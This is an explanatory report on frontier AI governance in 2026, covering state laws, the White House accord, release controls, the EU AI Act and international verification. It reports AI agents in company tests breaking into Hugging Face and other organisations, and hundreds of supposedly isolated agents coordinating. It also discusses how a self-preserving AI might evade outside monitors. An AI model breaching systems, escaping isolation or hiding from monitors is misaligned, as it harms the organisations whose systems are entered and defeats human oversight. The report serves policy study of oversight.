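California, New York and Illinois have made some of these sources of information legally required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers cannot avoid the laws by moving because, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, they reach any developer whose models people in those states can use.

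| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Much the same |
| What they must report | Framework, model reports and risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Framework; incidents within 72 hours | Framework, model reports and risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
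| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general; no outside audit | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general; no outside audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general; yearly outside audit for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
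| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) sets out the deadlines in the Illinois law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties. The highest fine, $3 million, is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, so fear of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably influences companies more than the fines do.

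The offices that receive the reports also need staff who can tell when a report is wrong. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The White House accord

There is no federal equivalent of these laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on what he prefers to call "super intelligence" with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to:

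- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

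All of this is voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or share them with the government, so the accord gives directors a better view of the company than it gives the public.

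NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. A public promise might still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as vague as "robust internal controls".

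Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its task is both to keep the United States in the lead and to protect Americans. These aims conflict whenever safety requires a company to slow down.

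*Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that the Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how far the federal government should regulate AI. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models and accountability for them.

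On 3 December the Force met the companies, and reports the next day gave a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum standards for these controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company also "will aim", rather than commit, to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The White House's wording refers to a committee of each company's own board, although iDNES.cz (2026) describes a single committee for all the companies.

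Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the importance of developing audit standards. They are due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess.

### How late did outsiders learn of the 2026 incidents?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests were probably responsible.

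On 26 August, OpenAI published its report alongside those of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The two outside reports made OpenAI's account much more credible. But outside investigators need a developer's records to reconstruct what its agents did, and the public had to wait until more than five weeks after OpenAI's discovery to read their findings.

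A strict deadline would have helped less than it seems, because a 72-hour rule would have allowed OpenAI to report on 23 July, 12 days after the attack began. California's law was already in force, but a break-in without injuries probably did not meet its definition of a critical incident.

OpenAI learned in August of the access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and 40 days later. Even ten days is more than three times the 72 hours that Illinois will allow. The state laws might not have helped Australia, because they require developers to report to state officials, not to the organisation whose system an AI has entered.

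Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. These breaches and the Hugging Face attack happened during the companies' own tests, so a law that required reports only when a developer released a model would not have covered them. The duty in California and Illinois to report risks from internal use is better suited to such cases. To their credit, the developers eventually disclosed what they had found, but outsiders can't tell from this how many incidents they missed.

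### Watching from outside

With a second, independent source of incident reports, outsiders could estimate how many incidents go unnoticed. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, outside observers find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The developers have caught 60% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they caught 60% of all incidents, there were about 20. The two lists cover only 16, so about 4 went unnoticed. The real number would be higher if both groups tended to spot the same conspicuous cases.

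Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that could provide such a source. It would analyse publicly available information (open-source intelligence) to look for AI systems operating outside human control. They worry that an agent might escape and acquire computing power for itself, or that an agent that a bank or ministry had legitimately installed might gradually go beyond what its operators intended. They think AI already has the abilities needed for the second.

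Outsiders can collect conversations that users post online. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Outsiders can also search public internet records for signs that an AI system has made unexpected connections or copied itself. Analysts could also compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does.

Some signs that an AI agent is at work are easy to hide. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do, but a future agent could work only during office hours. The most revealing evidence is often in cloud companies' private logs, which the body would have no power to demand. An agent running entirely on its owner's hardware leaves outsiders even less evidence.

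The body would be federated, so that universities, governments and volunteers in many countries could contribute. It would only monitor, leaving regulation and emergency response to others. Bollinger and colleagues suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two or three years, mostly from charitable foundations, with limits on any one donor's share. They would rule out direct funding from AI companies, but they acknowledge that foundations are not accountable to voters. Their evidence comes from published research and 14 anonymous interviews, and when they wrote in June they had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their methods on. They also acknowledge that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

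Bollinger and colleagues also warn that the monitoring body would become a "high-value target". Spies and rival companies would want the information it gathered about frontier AI, and an AI system trying to preserve itself might treat the monitors as a threat. They want the body's security to be as strong as that of the laboratories it would watch. Publishing its methods in detail would also teach people, and eventually AI systems, how to avoid detection. They would therefore share the most specific warning signs only with trusted specialists, which would leave the public less able to check the monitors' conclusions.

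## Who decides when a powerful AI model may be released, and to whom?

Until the spring of 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release their frontier models and who could use them. Some states had begun to demand safety documents, but no official had to approve a release. By the end of June, the White House had asked one company to hold back a model, and the Commerce Department had forced another to switch off two.

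### Release in stages

Companies have two common ways to limit a new model without withholding it altogether. In a staged release, they give it to a small group first and widen access as they learn how people use and misuse it. Under trusted access, they check who customers are and let those who pass use the model for tasks that the ordinary version refuses, such as searching a program for security flaws.

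Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mondaq reports that the company considered the model too dangerous for the public and gave it only to a trusted group made up of the US government and a few dozen security firms and large technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, according to Quartz (2026).

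Releasing a model to large technology companies first makes sense because a flaw is most dangerous between the moment an attacker finds it and the moment users install the repair. The maker of an operating system, for example, can then repair a flaw for hundreds of millions of people before criminals have the same tool. But early access also gives these companies an advantage over rivals that have to wait.

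Each extra partner makes it more likely that an outsider will gain access. If each partner had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% with 40 partners and 63% with 100. The developer could at least close a leaked account, but it cannot revoke access to stolen weights.

In June, Anthropic also released Mythos 5 for vetted users and a public version with added safeguards, Fable 5. Some accounts, including Mondaq's and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), mistakenly use the name Mythos 5 for Mythos Preview, the April model.

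### Guarding the weights

Checks on customers achieve little if someone steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal or misuse weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most operations by the most capable states. The researchers thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

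One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. A large model's weights may take up a terabyte, while its answers are mostly short pieces of text. If the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, it would take less than three hours. A low limit gives the company time to notice the theft, but it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive.

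On 5 June 2026 President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The help could include sharing information about threats and testing defences together. The Service, which advises Congress, warns that federal agencies also become targets if they collect sensitive details of models.

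### The case for a licence

Even a careful company has reasons to release a model too soon. The company earns the revenue, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an attack using the model, and if it waits, a rival may release one first. Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for government control in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that abilities soon spread to other developers.

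The paper proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Under the standards, a developer would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, and monitor it after release. To enforce them, a regulator might require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. Several of the paper's contributors worked for AI companies, and the group acknowledged that companies might gain too much influence over their regulator.

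A licence makes the developer show that a model is safe enough before anyone can be hurt. It also delays the model's release, and it is hard to know when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a model would be worth $10 million a day to its users, and a 30-day review might prevent an attack that would cost $50 billion. The delay costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack without the review is above 0.6%. Experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 0.1% or 5%.

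### Executive Order 14409

By early May 2026 the Commerce Department had agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House then drafted an order requesting access to new models 90 days before release. This would have given the Pentagon time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

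Trump rejected the draft because he feared that it would stifle innovation. On 2 June he signed a version with a period of up to 30 days. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
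2. The director of the NSA consults other agencies and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer voluntarily gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

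The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe it as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have exclusive access. If they had it for 60 days, the public would wait 90 in total, as it would have under the rejected draft. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and does not define a trusted partner. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue over a late review.

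The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help design a pathogen would not count. The process also requires skilled testers. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut the staff of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third, and the Treasury has little expertise in AI beyond threats to banks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

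The Commerce Department intervened before the new process was ready. Anthropic had let the government preview Fable 5 and had worked with officials to reduce its risks, according to Mondaq. But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release. Soon after the release, the government received a report, apparently from Amazon, of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

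At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

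Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted this result and used export controls because they were the available tool. The official's explanation to Axios supports that reading, since the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. American criminals could attack those systems as easily as foreign criminals could, so a ban that applied only to foreigners would not have solved the problem.

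On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then, businesses around the world had learned that a decision in Washington could, without warning, take away a tool they relied on. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' nationality, presumably to avoid having to shut out everyone if it received another such order.

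### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. The Miami Herald reports that the company had agreed to approve access one customer at a time.

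Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. Later that month, CNBC reported that under a programme called Gold Eagle, the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes this as shifting the decision from the companies to the government.

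The interventions divided Trump's supporters. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns that restricting access to American models endangers the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Foreign governments worried about their own access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was keeping American allies from the most powerful models.

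### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. The few known details come from journalists' sources. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the text says it cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

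Large developers have been able to read the AI review framework, but open-source developers mostly have not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework, which was still secret in mid-October. Adam Conner, a policy analyst at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, listed some of the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a model with a foreign government.

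In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. It said this was because they are American companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A later British test could delay a release or leave less time to fix any problems it found.

The voluntary accord of 29 September seemed to move away from government control over releases. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach after the review process of June. The dates that officials and companies set on 3 December, as CNA reports them, concern the companies' own controls and audits, not the government's review of releases. Neither the accord nor these dates remove the Commerce Department's power to send another letter like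 the one of 12 June.

### Is this licensing in practice?

De facto licensing often means a practice that works like licensing although no law requires permission. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the United States now has such a system because the government sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets early access, and has shown that it can remove a model whose developer does not cooperate. He thinks these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. He adds that because the rules are secret, the government could count one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

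The government denies this. Quartz reports that a White House official said the administration does not approve releases, companies take part voluntarily, and decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The order's text fits that account, but events in June and July are much harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic released a model against the government's wishes and lost it within days. OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, and Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

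Conner believes the treatment of Anthropic frightened OpenAI into agreeing. The timing makes this plausible, but a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's concerns, since it had already limited access to its own cybersecurity model.

The label therefore fits what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but two cases from one month do not show that every frontier model now needs permission. The best evidence against the label would be a developer that refused a government request without consequences, but no such case is publicly known. As long as reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell how many releases the government has delayed or allowed without delay.

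The American arrangement is harsher than an ordinary licence in one respect. A company can usually keep its licence unless the regulator shows grounds for taking it away, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes' notice even though it had let officials preview its model. Transformer, which says dangerous models probably need government oversight, calls this the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

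The Just Security essay is more suspicious of the companies. It describes the order as part of a "Chokepoint State", in which officials govern by controlling a few crucial points in a network and using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. In its view, large developers gain from a voluntary system because they help write the rules and become "trusted partners", while smaller rivals are left out. One law firm advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of being selected.

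Some later events support this prediction, especially that large developers were able to read a framework most open-source developers have not seen. But Anthropic, one of the leading firms, lost its best models for 18 days, and the decision to leave released open models alone helps some of the rivals that the essay expected the system to shut out. Axios quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the administration fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition.

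The security case for acting fast is serious. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months to write. Explaining the flaw in public might also have taught people how to exploit it. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But these reasons apply mainly to the first days. Once the department had lifted the controls, it could probably have explained in general terms what had gone wrong without helping an attacker.

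In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes a way to judge the review system without rejecting review altogether. De Mooy asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access and by what criteria, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. The order partly answers the question about time and none of the others. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

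She also shows that officials could publish more without revealing their tests. Export rules for encryption specified the key lengths that required a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Similarly, the NSA could describe the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. A developer could then predict before a training run whether the government was likely to want a review.

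De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time runs out, unless the government gives its reasons and names a law that lets it continue the restriction. This would prevent indefinite delays, but an official who discovered a real danger on day 29 and had no suitable law to use could not extend the restriction.

### What law allows it?

Trump signed the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and cited no statute for the review process. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but cannot impose a new licensing duty on companies unless Congress has provided for one. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory version. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, which the president probably had no power to impose anyway.

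Export-control law gave the Commerce Department stronger powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require licences for exports that threaten national security. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which helps explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a general rule. According to Mondaq, it has used these letters more often in recent years, including for Nvidia's chips.

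It is less clear whether using a model counts as an export. A foreigner who typed a question into Fable 5 received an answer, but the weights stayed on the company's servers. Congress is still considering a bill to give the department clear authority over remote access to chips, and its authority over remote access to models is similarly unclear. According to Mondaq, export controls had never before restricted foreign access to frontier models.

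Courts have had little chance to settle this question. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, although a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional or outside the department's powers. Anthropic, already in court against the Pentagon over a separate dispute, chose to negotiate. Legion's lawsuit could test the directive, but a judge may find little left to decide now that the controls have ended.

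### The European Union's published powers

The European Union's AI Act gives officials strong powers under a published law. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

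Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay €900 million, about 300 times the largest fine in the Illinois law.

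Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission usually begins by asking for information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can then demand that the developer reduce the risks and, in extreme cases, take the model off the European market.

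| | Review under Order 14409 | Commerce directive of 12 June | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No specific statute | Export-control law | Published EU law |
| What triggers action | Classified test of cyber ability | Officials' view of a security threat | Published duties and risk criteria |
| When officials act | Before release | After release | Mostly after release |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before partners get access; none after that | None published | A deadline in each request for information |
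| Consequence of refusal | None in the order | Civil or criminal penalties | Fines, restriction or recall |
| Challenge in court | The order creates no enforceable rights | Very limited | EU courts can review decisions and fines |

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

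The Commission took a harder tone after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that formal investigations were possible.

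The Commission has therefore begun with the mildest of its powers, and nobody yet knows whether it would use the strongest against a major American company. A recall would apply only in Europe. The Commission also has trouble finding out what has happened, as other outsiders do. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

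## Could states control advanced AI together?

The European Union can order a model off its own market, and the United States can cut off foreign users, but neither can stop a laboratory abroad from training a dangerous model. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification, because a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals.

### Why restraint can fail

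Suppose two states each decide whether to race to train more dangerous models or hold back. Each rates the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, they avoid the danger, and each rates the outcome 3. If only one races, it gains a military and economic lead and rates the outcome 4, while the other rates it 0. If both race, they share the danger and neither gains a lead, so each rates the outcome 1.

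State A does better by racing, whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the two states agree to hold back and can check on each other. If B catches A cheating in time, B starts racing too and each scores 1. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 80% chance of catching a cheat in time.

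| What the states do | Scores without verification (A, B) | Average scores with verification (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A cheat now scores 1.6 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. If the chance of catching a cheat is p, cheating scores 4 − 3p on average, which is less than 3 when p is above one third. But if a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would score 10 − 9p, and verification would have to catch more than 78% of cheats to deter cheating. Verification therefore has to be more reliable when a government expects a lead in AI to be more decisive.

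Holding back alone scores 0.8 and racing scores 1, so even with good verification neither state wants to stop first, and they have to stop together. Verification also doesn't help with a government that scores "both race" above "both hold back", perhaps because it expects to win and thinks the danger is small. That government would need to be persuaded of the danger before it cared about inspections.

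### Inspectors, a shared laboratory, a treaty or a threat

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed a model. The power to restrict deployment would go beyond the powers of the IAEA, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council but does not license reactors.

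*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international agency certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check whether those rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI developed in countries that failed. This import ban would not require an army or a Security Council vote, but members would find it very expensive to use against the United States or China.

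A joint laboratory could be much more or much less powerful than an inspectorate, depending on whether it had a monopoly. A laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would pool money and researchers but leave everyone else free to build what they liked. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose giving a single secure laboratory a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. This would end the race between members, but enforcing the moratorium would still require inspectors, and the members would have to agree on who got the results.

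Barnett analyses a treaty, based on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, whose members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains would otherwise soon make the limit largely ineffective. A high limit would cap the largest runs, but setting it low enough would halt most progress at the frontier. The treaty would not require a joint laboratory, and people could go on using existing models.

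The timing of such a treaty matters because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres if members stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, but if members stop afterwards, inspectors also have to watch small clusters that could run a copy.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Fujimoto and Benz explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre.

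Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but the threat is different. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to strike a rival that has only trained a model. That state must distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial training run. If its officials had a 5% chance each year of ordering an attack by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40%. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

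Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states seeking dominance through AI already face the threat of sabotage, because no great power would stand by while a rival gained complete dominance. They want to make this standoff more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities. That is sensible if sabotage is coming anyway. But the threat of sabotage is a poor substitute for verification, because a state needs good information about its rival to make the threat safely, and it could use that information to enforce an agreement instead.

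### Layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which could measure, for example, network traffic or power use. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

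Several imperfect layers can together catch most cheats. If each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat and their failures were unrelated, the three that rely on people would catch 66% of cheats, and all six would catch 88%. In the earlier example, 66% would be enough if a secret lead were worth 4, but not if it were worth 10. Failures are often related, though. A government that can frighten one engineer into silence can probably frighten the others, which would weaken all three human layers at once.

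These layers are most useful at sites inspectors already know about, so a treaty would also need a list of data centres and a count of chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Could it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and visits | Whether the chips and power supply match the declaration | Leave a site off the list or call it military | Yes, if states admit inspectors |
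| Chip records | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggle chips or make them secretly | Partly, but many older chips would be missing |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared buildings, cooling systems and power lines | Use small or underground sites | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, or the real purpose of known ones | Threaten staff | Yes, but less well in closed societies |
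| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Tamper with the device or disguise the work | After more development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of the work | Exploit a flaw or use older chips | After more research |

States could begin with methods that arms inspectors and spies already use, which are best at finding large, undeclared projects. To show that a declared data centre is obeying a limit on training, without revealing everything else it does, states would need devices and chips that engineers have yet to finish. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies still need to be built or tested against determined opponents.

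Military data centres are a particular problem. Barnett points out that even an honest state must convince its rivals that these sites contain no large unmonitored clusters, and it may refuse to let them inspect the sites. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the models, but the owners would lose the income from running the models.

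Secret research may be easier to notice than secret chips, because few people can advance frontier AI research and a government would struggle to recruit many of the best without anyone noticing their absence. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work. Secret research will become harder to notice if AI systems can do it themselves.

How well states can verify a treaty also depends on what it limits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm, and experts disagree about what existing tests prove. A limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a promise to build only safe models, because inspectors can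 at least count chips and measure electricity.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his promise about outside evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, since the other steps need rivals to take part. An agreement among companies to slow down could break competition law and would not bind a developer that stayed out.

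China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the dialogue.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China says it respects that wording, but it still uses "artificial intelligence".

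A channel between the US and China for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing might think they were under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an "incident" under the text and who will be at each end of the line.

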